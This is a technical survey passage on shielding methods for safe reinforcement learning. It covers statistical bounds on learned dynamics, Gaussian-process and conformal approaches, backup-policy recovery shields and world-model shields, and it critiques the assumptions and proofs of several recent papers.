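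Neither Brorholt and colleagues nor Suilen and colleagues make this correction. They divide the error probability over the transitions but not over the sample counts, so their nominal confidence levels of 90% and 99% do not hold for a model that the program keeps recomputing. Both also center the Hoeffding interval on a smoothed estimate instead of the observed frequency, as Galesloot and colleagues do.

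The correction makes the shield stricter but still practical. If the operator wants 95% confidence for the fast lane at every count up to 20,000, each interval needs an error probability of 0.0000025. After 11,500 moves with 23 falls, the correction raises the upper bound on the fall probability from 0.0030 to 0.0047, so a risk-budget shield with a limit of 10% allows 22 fast moves per run instead of 35.

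With intervals of this kind, a risk-budget shield could even collect data on the actions it restricts without letting any action bypass it. Before there are any data, a fast move has a worst-case risk of 1, so the 10% budget lets the agent make one fast move per run with a probability of 10%, provided that it otherwise stays in the slow lane. A thousand runs then yield about 100 fast moves. If none ends in a fall, the corrected upper bound on the risk drops to 0.127, and the agent may make one fast move in about 79% of the next thousand runs. If two of the roughly 890 fast moves made by then end in falls, the bound drops to 0.021, which is low enough to allow almost five fast moves per run. With 95% confidence, no run in this process exceeds the 10% risk limit, as long as the shield changes only between runs.

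Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test such a scheme, since they compute the shield once from simulator data. The scheme depends on a nonzero risk limit and a lane that the operator knows to be safe. It also does not reduce the number of falls needed to gather the information. 11,500 fast moves still cause about 23 falls on average, but the moves are spread over enough runs that each run stays within its risk limit.

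### Learning the transition graph as well

Two earlier methods don't require the graph. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) build an automaton from the agent's experience during training. Their program stores the sequences of actions and observations as a tree, then merges nodes that appear to behave alike. If an action led to a crash at one node, the shield also blocks it at every node merged with that one, even where the agent has never tried it.

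The standard merging algorithm merges two nodes unless the data contradict the merge. Early in training there are few data, so it merges too many nodes and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore require two nodes to share a long enough sequence of matching behavior before merging them. They then solve the same kind of safety game as for a classical shield, except that they treat an action as safe if the agent has never tried it in that state.

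The paper's theorem guarantees safety if the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. The classical proof relies on the same premise, and a learner cannot detect when it has become true. Given enough varied data, the merging algorithm will find a correct automaton, but the shield may block the actions needed to collect those data. The paper argues for safety only in the limit, if the agent eventually tries every available action in sufficiently long episodes.

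The method had the fewest training episodes with undesired behavior on all seven benchmarks, averaged over 30 runs each. In a car-racing game, the number fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a small grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the final controllers were safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without a shield. The method assumes that the system is deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's observable move are fixed, and the experimenters removed all other randomness from the benchmarks. The assumption fails, for example, on a floor where a robot sometimes slips for no visible reason.

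Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow for such randomness. Their program merges two nodes if statistical tests show no significant difference in what follows them, producing an MDP with estimated probabilities. From this model they compute a per-action threshold shield with a two-step lookahead, and they repeat this every 1,000 episodes.

During training, an untried action is assumed to leave the agent's safety unchanged. The proposed final shield instead assumes that any untried action leads to a violation. The switch makes sense because the agent no longer needs to explore and loses little when the shield blocks untried actions.

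In the larger zigzag mazes tested by Tappler and colleagues, which have pits beside slippery tiles, shielded agents started reaching the goal in about half the time unshielded agents took, and they violated safety less often. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal reliably after 30,000 episodes. The shield made hardly any difference, however, in mazes where the pits were farther from the best route. In the largest zigzag maze, the number of violations varied widely between runs until the end of training, and the researchers suggest that some of the learned models did not capture the relevant dangers.

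Both methods treat untried actions as harmless and learn about dangers only from experience, so each kind of accident has to happen at least once before the shield can prevent it. Such a shield can considerably reduce repeated accidents, but it is unsuitable where even one accident is unacceptable.

### Exploring with a proof of safety

Roderick and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), is safe during exploration. The agent learns about dangerous actions by practising similar ones where mistakes do no harm. Their example is a tightrope walker who trains on a rope a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

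ASE maintains a set of state-action pairs it has established as safe, and the agent never leaves this set. ASE first computes the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favorable model consistent with the data. If all the actions on the policy's route are in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent takes actions from the safe set that provide information about the actions on the route that are not yet in the set. ASE adds a new action only when it has determined every state the action can lead to and found a safe way back from all of them.

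The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The theorem also bounds the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy.

This requires far more prior knowledge than the methods that only reduce accidents:

- The engineer supplies a set of safe actions that contains the starting state, within which the agent can travel freely.
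- The engineer knows which actions are immediately dangerous. The agent has to learn only which actions lead to danger later.
- For any two state-action pairs, the engineer knows which outcomes correspond and a limit on how much their probabilities differ.
- Every real transition has at least a known minimum probability p_min.
- From every action worth adding, there is a safe way back, and each step of it closely resembles an action that is already in the safe set. The differences in outcome probabilities may add up to no more than a quarter of p_min.
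- The agent can reach any state in a connected safe region within a reasonable number of steps.

The similarity condition is the most demanding. With a p_min of 0.001, the engineer has to know that two actions differ by at most 0.00025 before anyone has tried the dangerous one. The number of samples in the theorem is also very large, growing with the number of states divided by the square of p_min. For the robot's 102 states and a p_min of 0.001, that is about 100 million samples per state-action pair, ignoring constant factors. Roderick and colleagues do not intend this as a tight estimate.

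ASE never reached a dangerous state in five trials in each of two small simulated worlds, a grid of islands and a platform game. Three standard exploration methods reached between 83 and 5,016 dangerous states on average, even though they had the same information about similar actions. The experiments used practical settings for the number of samples and the error probability, so they support the algorithm more than the particular constants in the theorem.

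ASE would keep the two-lane robot in the slow lane forever, because the algorithm accepts no risk and a fast move can end in the pit. But the operator could borrow the idea of practising elsewhere. Suppose the warehouse builds a practice lane with a padded pit, and an engineer can show that the chance of a fall there differs from the real one by at most 0.0005. The 11,500 test moves then cause 23 harmless falls. Adding 0.0005 to the upper bound of 0.0030 gives 0.0035 for the real lane, so a risk-budget shield with a limit of 10% allows 30 fast moves per run instead of 35. The 0.0005 has to come from knowledge of the two floors, since no number of moves in the practice lane can confirm it.

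## Shielding continuous systems with learned dynamics

The methods so far learn probabilities by counting, so the agent has to take the same action in the same state many times. A physical robot's state is made up of real numbers such as position, heading and speed, and these almost never repeat exactly. Almost every state-action pair therefore has at most one recorded trial. After one trial, with an error probability of 0.000005, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an outcome that did not occur runs from 0 to 0.9999975, which excludes almost no values.

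More data barely helps without an assumption about the dynamics. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) proves that, without such an assumption, no confidence interval for the average outcome in a state can become arbitrarily narrow if the possible states far outnumber the square of the sample size. Six coordinates, each measured to one part in a hundred, give 10¹² states, so the result applies to samples much smaller than a million. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that, without assumptions, intervals that must contain the next outcome with a stated probability at every individual state have infinite expected length.

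Testing some states of a continuous system can't by itself show that the states between them are safe. If tests at two points 10 cm apart on a floor show no danger, there could still be a 5 cm hole between them, and the test results would be the same. An engineer can either assume that nearby states behave similarly, and state how similarly, or give up the claim about each state and accept a guarantee that holds on average over runs.

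### Dividing the state space into cells

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, assume that nearby states behave similarly and reduce the continuous system to an interval MDP. The system follows

x(k + 1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k),

where x is the state, u is one of finitely many actions, f is unknown, and v is random noise. No component of v exceeds a known size σᵥ. Without such a limit, the noise would eventually push the system out of any bounded region, and no shield could keep it safe forever.

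They learn f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function's value at a new point and gives a standard deviation for the prediction. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related, so it encodes the engineer's assumptions about behavior between data points. In deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the states before the kernel compares them, which usually makes the predictions more accurate.

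With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction for one component of the next state is off by at most

ε(x, δ) = σ_D(x) · √(B² − γ) + √( (λ/2) · ln(2/δ) ).

The standard deviation σ_D(x) is large where data are sparse. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which measures how sharply f varies relative to the kernel. γ is the part of B² that the data account for. The second term covers the noise in the data, and λ grows with σᵥ.

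The engineer has to supply B. Data can show that a proposed B is too small but can't confirm that it is large enough, because the hole between the two tested points raises the norm without affecting the data. Deep kernel learning adds another difficulty because the bound takes the kernel as given, but in the two-dimensional experiments the network that defines the kernel was trained on the same data later used in the bound.

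The next step is to divide the state space into cells, each of which becomes one state of the interval MDP. This makes the model less precise. Suppose a robot drives parallel to the edge of a loading dock, 15 cm away, and noise shifts it sideways by at most 1 cm per step, so it cannot fall off in fewer than 16 steps. The learned model correctly predicts no sideways drift, but its error bound is 2 cm.

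With cells 10 cm wide, the robot is in the cell from 10 to 20 cm, and the abstraction has to allow for every position in it. From 10 cm, the noise and the prediction error together can move the robot to 7 cm, which is in the next cell. The abstraction then has to allow for every position between 0 and 10 cm, including those from which the second step can take the robot over the edge. The table shows how the result depends on the cell width and the prediction error.

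| Cell width | Prediction error | Fewest steps to a fall in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 2 cm | 2 |
| 1 cm | 2 cm | 6 |
| 0.1 cm | 2 cm | 6 |
| 0.1 cm | 0.5 cm | 11 |
| 0.1 cm | 0 | 16 |

Smaller cells help at first, but once they are less than 1 cm wide, only a better model helps. Smaller cells also require much more computation, because in six dimensions, halving their width multiplies the number of cells by 64 and the number of possible transitions by 4,096.

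Reed and Lahijanian bound the probability of a transition from cell q to cell q′ by predicting where all of q goes for each range of noise values. The lower bound is the total probability of the noise ranges for which the entire prediction falls inside q′, after shrinking q′ by the error bound ε on every side. The upper bound is the total probability of those for which the prediction touches q′, after expanding q′ by ε. In n dimensions, they then account for the chance that the error bound fails by multiplying the lower bound by (1 − δ)ⁿ and raising the upper bound accordingly.

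This last adjustment treats a failed error bound as a new random event at every step. For a given dataset, though, the bound in a cell either holds on every visit or fails on every visit. The printed inequality also applies to a single state, while the abstraction uses it with the same δ for the worst state in a cell. It would be cleaner to use an error bound that holds throughout each cell, divide δ among all cells, actions and dimensions, and report the result as a confidence level separate from the violation probability.

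The shield itself limits total risk. For each cell, the algorithm computes the highest violation probability that any sequence of allowed actions could produce under the worst probabilities in the intervals. It removes actions whose violation probability reaches the threshold p, then recomputes the probabilities and repeats until there are none left to remove. Reed and Lahijanian describe the result as the maximal set of safe policies. But the shield blocks some policies whose total risk is within the limit. Like the pessimistic shield of Heck and colleagues, it would make the two-lane robot save its fast moves for the end of the run. If no action in a cell passes, the shield keeps the least dangerous one, and the guarantee does not cover that cell.

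They set p to 5% and tested two systems. The first has two dimensions, and the model used 1,000 data points per action. Building the interval MDP took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. A million simulated runs of 1,000 steps in each of three environments produced no violations.

The second system is an Earth-observing satellite in a realistic simulator, with 35 actions and six safety variables, including battery power and the speed of the wheels that turn the satellite. The model used 125,000 data points per action and 51,450 cells, only about six per dimension. Building the interval MDP took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes. For the requirement "stay safe for the next two steps", where a step is one minute, the shield guaranteed safety in 59.6% of the cells, and in 20.4% no action passed the shield's check. For "stay safe forever",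 it found no safe action in any cell.

A thousand shielded satellites then followed random policies for ten orbits, and none failed, while every unshielded satellite failed. This is good evidence for the shield, but the theorem covers only two minutes of the roughly 15 hours that ten orbits take. A random policy is also an easier test than a trained agent, which would seek out high-reward actions whose risk the model underestimates.

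### Handing over to a backup policy

Cells take so much computation because the shield is computed in advance for the whole state space. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) check only the system's current state. They use a backup policy, a simple controller that takes over when the agent's action can't be shown to be safe. They also use an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves under the backup policy. For a robot approaching the edge of a dock, the backup policy could be braking, and the invariant set could contain all the states in which the robot stands still on the dock.

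Before each action, the shield makes the following check:

1. Predict the next state if the agent takes its proposed action.

2. Predict the N states after that if the backup policy takes over.

3. Surround each predicted state with an ellipsoid, a region meant to contain the true state except with a small tolerance.

4. Allow the agent's action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise use the backup policy.

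Suppose the robot is about to accelerate, and the model predicts that braking afterwards would stop it 12 cm from the edge, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the margin is 3.72 standard deviations, or 7.4 cm, so the shield lets the robot accelerate. With sparser data, the standard deviation might be 4 cm. The margin would then be 14.9 cm, which is more than the predicted 12 cm, so the shield would make the robot brake now.

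The proof is by induction. The run starts in the invariant set, where the backup policy can keep it safe. If the shield allows an action, it has confirmed that recovery is possible afterwards. If it doesn't, the recovery plan from the previous step still applies. The confirmation at step t may be wrong with probability εₜ, the tolerance for that step, so the total risk is at most the sum of the tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.0001 over 200 steps, the risk is at most 2%. For an unlimited run, the tolerances can shrink over time so that their sum stays below the limit.

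The shield uses one Gaussian process per dimension. The prediction for the second step starts from an uncertain state, and the exact distribution of the result has no convenient formula. Goodall and Belardinelli replace it with a normal distribution of the same mean and covariance, a technique called moment matching, and repeat this for every step. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the ellipsoid check is valid, with probability at least 1 − δ, under three premises:

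- The dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. This is easy to verify for the backup policy, which is linear. For the dynamics, data can show only that the multiple is at least a certain size, so the upper limit has to come from physics. That is difficult for a legged robot, whose velocity jumps when its foot hits the ground.

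- The model's error bounds are calibrated. Some number β exists such that the prediction error never exceeds β times the total predicted variance. This again follows from an assumed limit on a norm. Tests on new data can expose a badly calibrated model but can't establish the premise for every state.

- The higher-order terms of the true distributions, such as skewness, are negligible, so that a normal distribution is a good substitute. An engineer can test this by drawing samples from the learned model, although the test doesn't establish it for the real system.

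The paper reports such tests for the third premise, with 5,000 samples per step, and concludes that the premise broadly holds. But in the first obstacle-avoidance task, the distribution failed at least one test at 13 of 21 steps and became more skewed over time. Tests on samples this large can detect deviations too small to matter. However, the shield depends on outcomes with a probability of one in 10,000, and 5,000 samples provide little evidence about outcomes that rare.

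The second premise is also weaker than the proof needs. The shield sets its margin from the tolerance alone, without using β, and the premise allows β to be so large that the true error exceeds this margin.

Two further gaps are easier to close. The margin comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which is correct for a single flat boundary such as the edge of the dock. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid with the paper's default of 3.82 standard deviations contains 99.4% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%. The proof also applies the tolerance for a single step to the entire recovery, although any of the N + 1 ellipsoids could miss the true state. With N = 20, a margin of about 5.5 standard deviations would close both gaps.

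Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in ten simulated environments with 2 to 11 dimensions, including balancing a pole on a cart, avoiding obstacles and a hopping robot. At the end of training, the measured safety probability, averaged over five runs, was 1.000 in every environment, and the guaranteed values were between 0.90 and 0.99. The guaranteed values match a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, not the 0.00001 given in the paper's table caption. In seven environments, the shielded agent earned at least as much reward as any other method without violations. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data, so the guarantee doesn't hold from the first step of training.

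The dynamics in these experiments were also less unknown than the paper's title suggests. The experimenters derived the backup policies from the simulators' own dynamics, and they computed the invariant sets for the pole and a car in a valley from the true equations. The paper states that it assumes access to both the policies and the sets. For the hopping robot, the experimenters checked each candidate set with 256 simulated runs, which doesn't prove that a set is invariant. Even if no run left the set, the chance of leaving it could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. The set was so small that the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot stood still.

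A check in the pole task reportedly took 1.65 seconds with 1,000 data points and a recovery horizon of 20 steps, which, if taken at face value, is far too slow for balancing a real pole. Simulating recoveries and counting the failures instead would require about 46,000 simulations per action for a tolerance of 0.0001 at 99% confidence. Exact Gaussian process computations grow with the cube of the number of data points. The authors also expect difficulties above about 20 dimensions.

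### Bounding the error from held-out runs

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, make no assumption about smoothness. They use conformal prediction, which derives an error bound from the errors a model makes on data held back from training. Their method verifies a finished policy instead of blocking individual actions:

1. Train a neural network to predict the next state, and fix the policy.

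2. Record new runs from random start states, and compare each with the network's prediction from the start state alone.

3. For every step t, choose a bound ηₜ that covers most of the errors at that step.

4. For a new start state, predict the run and surround the state at step t with a region of radius ηₜ. The start state passes if none of these regions contains an unsafe state.

The bound in the third step comes from a ranking argument. If the errors from 1,000 recorded runs and one new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001. It is therefore no larger than the 901st smallest recorded error with a probability of at least 901/1001, or just over 90%. This holds even if the network predicts badly, although the bound will then be large.

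The requirement applies to whole runs, so the bounds for all K steps must hold at the same time. One way to ensure this is to divide the 10% error probability among the steps. With 1,000 runs and 50 steps, each bound is then the second-largest recorded error, and with more than 100 steps, 1,000 runs are too few to give a finite bound. The other way is to score each run by its largest weighted error over all steps. The two methods usually gave almost the same result in the experiments. In both, the bound for step 50 comes from errors observed at step 50, so it already includes the error accumulated over earlier steps.

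Ma and colleagues then check N further start states. If a share r of them pass, their Theorem 1 states that the probability of a safe run is at least

( r − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the error probability of the conformal bounds. With their settings of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 82.9% even if every start state passes. The method therefore can't certify a risk below 17% without different settings.

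The theorem also assumes that the conformal bounds hold with probability 1 − α for every fixed start state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over start states. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the stronger guarantee is out of reach for continuous inputs, because a method that provided it for every possible distribution would have to include any given outcome in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. If the bounds fail mainly on the start states that passed, multiplying by 1 − α overstates the safety.

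Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α fixes this, because a run can be unsafe only if its start state fails the check or its true path leaves the predicted regions. If all the start states pass, subtraction gives 87.0%, slightly more than the theorem does, because the factor 1 − δ becomes a separate confidence level. If only half pass, it gives 37.0%, compared with the theorem's 40.2%.

A much simpler calculation gives a stronger result without a learned model. The calibration data are 1,000 real runs of the fixed policy. If none of them contains a violation, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts the probability of a violation in a new run below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Like the conformal method, this calculation assumes that new runs resemble the recorded ones. The conformal method's advantage is that it can indicate before a run whether a particular start state looks safe. Ma and colleagues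 also use an approximate version of it during training to steer the policy towards behavior they can verify.

The paper tests its method in seven settings, including a pole on a cart, lane following, drones and a simulated car with 72 observation dimensions. In the pole task, the method could verify safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five methods compared with it had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Over much longer runs, its policies spent very little time in unsafe states, though several competing methods earned more reward in some tasks. Training took between 60,000 and 9 million simulated steps on one type of consumer graphics card, and the paper reports no running times.

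### When the shield changes the data

The ranking argument fails if the new run comes from a different distribution than the recorded ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes exchangeability as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. Even a shield that works as intended can break this condition, because overriding the agent's actions can change the distribution of runs.

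Suppose an engineer records runs of an agent that stays in the middle of a dock, and the learned model's position error is below 2 cm in 90% of them. A shield with a 2 cm margin then lets the agent drive close to the edge, where the floor slopes and the model has never been tested. If 30% of the shielded runs go there and the error exceeds 2 cm in all of them, the share of runs within the bound drops from 90% to 63%. Recording more runs in the middle of the dock would not reveal the problem. In general, this share falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of recorded and shielded runs, but an engineer rarely knows this distance.

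Several recent papers describe a circular problem in which calibrating a controller for safety changes the behavior that the calibration data recorded. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its system may switch between the normal and the safe controller differently in operation than it did during calibration. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), the safety margin computed from the first dataset changes how the controller moves, other agents react, and the dataset no longer describes their behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since recalibrating changes the controller again.

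Corrections exist, but each requires knowledge about the change. Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble the new ones, which requires the ratio between the probability densities of the new and recorded runs. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such quantities are hard to evaluate in high dimensions, which has held back these methods in practice. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead adds an offset to the error bound whenever the policy changes, but the engineer has to limit how much the change can affect the errors. Adaptive methods adjust the bound after observing new errors, so they react only once the bound has failed.

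The simplest remedy is to calibrate the agent and its shield as one system. The engineer keeps both unchanged while recording new runs with the shield on, and recalibrates after every change to either. This works for a finished system but not for an agent that is still learning, because its policy changes with every update.

### Comparing the assumptions

| | Reed and Lahijanian | Goodall and Belardinelli | Ma and colleagues |
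|---|---|---|---|
| What the theorem covers | Any agent under the shield, from every verified cell | Any agent under the shield, from the invariant set | One fixed policy, on average over start states |
| What the data cannot confirm | The limit B on the norm of f | A similar norm limit, and the invariant set | That future runs resemble the recorded ones |
| Largest system tested | 6 dimensions, guarantee for two steps | 11 dimensions, invariant set tested only by simulation | 72 observation dimensions |

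The systems with more dimensions come with weaker claims. Reed and Lahijanian attempt a claim about every state in a cell and every agent, while Ma and colleagues make one about the average run of a single policy, for which the number of dimensions hardly matters. The 72-dimensional car therefore does not show that conformal methods solve the problem that stopped the satellite shield at two steps.

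The backup method is the most practical of the three for a robot that can stop reliably. Braking is easy to analyze without a learned model, the invariant set is obvious, and the learned model has to be accurate only over the stopping distance. Engineers can also compare measured stopping distances with the predicted ellipsoids. A satellite or an aircraft in flight cannot stop this way, so finding a large enough invariant set may be harder than learning the dynamics.

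## Shielding with neural world models and learned risk estimates

The cell and Gaussian process methods cannot handle an agent that learns from camera images. A 64-by-64 image with three values per pixel has 12,288 dimensions, and Gaussian processes become difficult to use at around 20. A shield can instead use a world model, which is a neural network trained to predict the results of an agent's actions. The model compresses each image into a much smaller latent state and predicts how that state changes. The shield can then simulate many possible futures, called rollouts, and block an action if too many of them are unsafe. The engineer only has to supply labels that mark violations as they happen.

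### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced the first such shield for Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on simulated experience. The shield uses a network that labels latent states as safe or unsafe, trained on the violations the agent has experienced. Before each action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 rollouts of two to six steps, each starting with the proposed action and then following the agent's policy. If the share of unsafe rollouts exceeds a threshold, such as 15%, the shield tries other actions until it finds a safe rollout. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

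He et al. acknowledge that their framework loses the formal guarantees of classical shielding. Safety in the real environment depends on how accurately the world model reproduces it, and the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn to recognise them. They also leave the shield off at the start of training, because an untrained network might label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring.

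Even a perfect world model would not make this shield reliable, because it uses so few rollouts. With 20 rollouts and a threshold of 15%, an action with a 30% risk passes about 11% of the time.

The shield still prevented many violations. In a fixed grid world that the agent observed as images, it reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode and from 2,306 to 1,262 over all of training. Reward rose from 13,148 to 15,067. Agents trained for twice as long with constrained policy optimisation had 13.4 violations per test episode. A shield with direct access to the simulator prevented all violations in training and testing, but its agent earned a reward of only 12,468. When the grid changed from episode to episode, latent shielding reduced test violations from 33.7 to 4.5 but training violations only from 15,309 to 14,018.

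### Accepting an action from a count of safe rollouts

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into a method with a theorem about its error. They use DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. The shield makes the following check:

1. From the current latent state, simulate the proposed action and let the agent's own policy choose the actions after it. Repeat this m times.

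2. Compute the share of rollouts that contain no violation within n steps.

3. Accept the action if this share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the tolerated risk and ε is a margin for error. Otherwise use a backup policy, which the agent also learns inside the world model.

The requirement covers only the next n steps, so it doesn't bound the total risk of a run. The two-lane robot survives 30 fast moves with 94.2% probability, so it could take the fast lane on every move and still meet a requirement of 90% over 30 steps. A rejection also doesn't show that the backup policy can prevent the accident, because the rollouts never test that policy.

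If the rollouts came from the real environment, Hoeffding's inequality would put the estimate within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, for

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 rollouts. The theorem for a world model requires

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²,

or 2,952 rollouts. The proof reserves half of the margin for errors in the world model, so the sampling error has to fit into the other half, and halving a sampling error takes four times as many rollouts.

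### The error that more rollouts leave behind

Suppose the world model's distribution over next states is within a total variation distance α of the true distribution in every state. By the same argument as for the Tη bound, the estimated risk over n steps can then be wrong by up to nα. With α = 0.001 and n = 30, this is 0.03. More rollouts don't reduce this error, because they only bring the average closer to the world model's own probability.

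| Rollouts | Sampling error at 95% confidence | Model error | Largest combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 738 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 2,952 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

The theorem assumes that α is at most ε/n, and its proof bounds the model error by nα/2. This bound is too low by a factor of two, because the proof compares the distributions of single states, while a violation can occur at any step of a run. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step and the model contains no failures. After 30 steps, the probability of having failed is 0.0296 in the system and 0 in the model, but the proof allows a difference of only 0.015. Model error can therefore use up almost the entire margin when α ≤ ε/n, leaving almost nothing for sampling error. Requiring α ≤ ε/(2n) corrects this.

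Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments used 512 rollouts, a horizon of 30 steps, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09. The theorem's formula gives a confidence of only 75% for these settings, but this is pessimistic. The shield accepts an action only if at most five of the 512 rollouts are unsafe, and an action with a 10% risk in the model would produce 51 unsafe rollouts on average, so sampling error is a minor concern. The corrected condition on the model is much harder to meet, since it requires α to be at most 0.0015 in every state.

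### Whether training can establish the model's accuracy

Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition on every state quite strong and suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant states may be enough. For models built from counts, they prove how many visits are sufficient. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, reaching α = 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 103 million trials of each action in a single state.

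They have no such number for a neural world model. They prove that an accurate prediction of the next latent state implies an accurate prediction of the next real state, if the latent state keeps all the information in the history that is relevant to the real state. DreamerV3's training loss penalises inaccurate latent predictions, so they minimise it "in the hope that" the rollout bound applies.

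A low training loss does not establish this. The loss is an average over recorded experience, while the theorem requires a limit for every state, including the rare ones just before an accident. In a random environment, the loss also measures something other than the model's error. It compares the model's prediction of the latent state before the next image arrives with its estimate afterwards, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose the next image shows the result of a fair coin toss. A perfect model predicts each result with probability one half, and the image then reveals the result. The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the model has no error.

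Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses it to extend the rollout bound to continuous states and actions. For the coin toss, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.59, which is useless. Establishing α = 0.001 this way would require a KL divergence of at most 0.000002.

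α does not include other errors, such as those of the learned network that classifies simulated states as violations. In the 2023 experiments, the world model simulates only 15 steps, and a second network, called a safety critic, estimates the expected cost of later violations. A rollout counts as safe if its total cost is below that of a single violation at step 30. With a discount factor of 0.997, which the researchers list for this method in later experiments, the cutoff is 92% of the full cost of a violation. A rollout can therefore count as safe even if the critic correctly estimates a 50% chance of a violation after step 15. If every rollout from a state is like this, the state passes the check with an estimated risk of zero.

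### Violations and scores in Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games, training each agent for 10 million steps. The table gives the number of violations during training, then the best episode score. All three agents use DreamerV3, and the second has a Lagrangian penalty for violations.

| Game | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745; 14,738 | 16,802; 19,832 | 12,638; 44,467 |
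| Double Dunk | 877,499; 24 | 359,018; 24 | 66,248; 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933; 2,369 | 174,217; 2,365 | 132,147; 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476; 97,000 | 567,559; 97,200 | 10,936; 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641; 4,860 | 64,679; 1,940 | 40,147; 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% and 97%. The researchers suggest that scores held up or rose because avoiding violations also helps an agent win points in these games. But they trained each agent only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. In Enduro, Rainbow, an agent with neither a world model nor a shield, had only 108,000 violations. Testing the theorem would require counting how often an accepted action led to a violation within 30 steps, which the totals don't show.

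Reward and safety conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks with hazards on the ground. In these tasks, the agent kept steering through a hazard on the shortest route to its goal while the shield kept braking, and rewards varied widely. In the 2024 version, Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalized the agent's own policy for unsafe behavior, which made training more stable.

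### Checking the backup policy instead

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) simulates or estimates what happens if the backup policy takes over after the proposed action. It enforces regular safety properties, which are requirements whose violations a finite automaton can detect. One example is "after picking up a diver, the submarine surfaces within 30 steps". As in the classical construction, it combines the automaton's state with the environment's state.

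The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever reaching the automaton's error state. Late violations count as much as early ones in its training. At step t, the shield accepts an action if taking it and then following the backup policy would lead to a violation with probability below a step limit pₜ. The step limits add up to at most p, the limit for the whole run. The total risk is then at most p for any agent, according to the theorem.

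This is almost right, but the proof doesn't add the backup policy's own risk to the step limits, and the theorem allows that risk to be as high as p at the start of a run. Suppose a robot first has to cross a ramp where it has a 4% chance of falling whatever it does. The limit p is 5%, which the designer divides equally among 100 moves, or 0.05% each. The shield rejects the first action, and the backup policy crosses the ramp with the same 4% risk. The shield can then accept 99 moves with a risk of 0.04% each, which brings the total risk to 7.7%. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the backup policy's initial risk from p and dividing only the rest among the moves.

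Equal division also wastes much of the limit, as it did for the two-lane robot. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore propose carrying the unused budget forward and subtracting only the immediate risk of each action. This gives every next state the same budget, even if some are dangerous for the backup policy too. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a room where the backup policy fails 10% of the time or to a room where it never fails. The average risk is 5%, so a limit of 6% permits the toss. If the robot reaches the safe room, it may take almost 6% risk there, which brings the total risk across both outcomes to nearly 8%. The risk-budget shield avoids this because its budgets have to average out across the next states.

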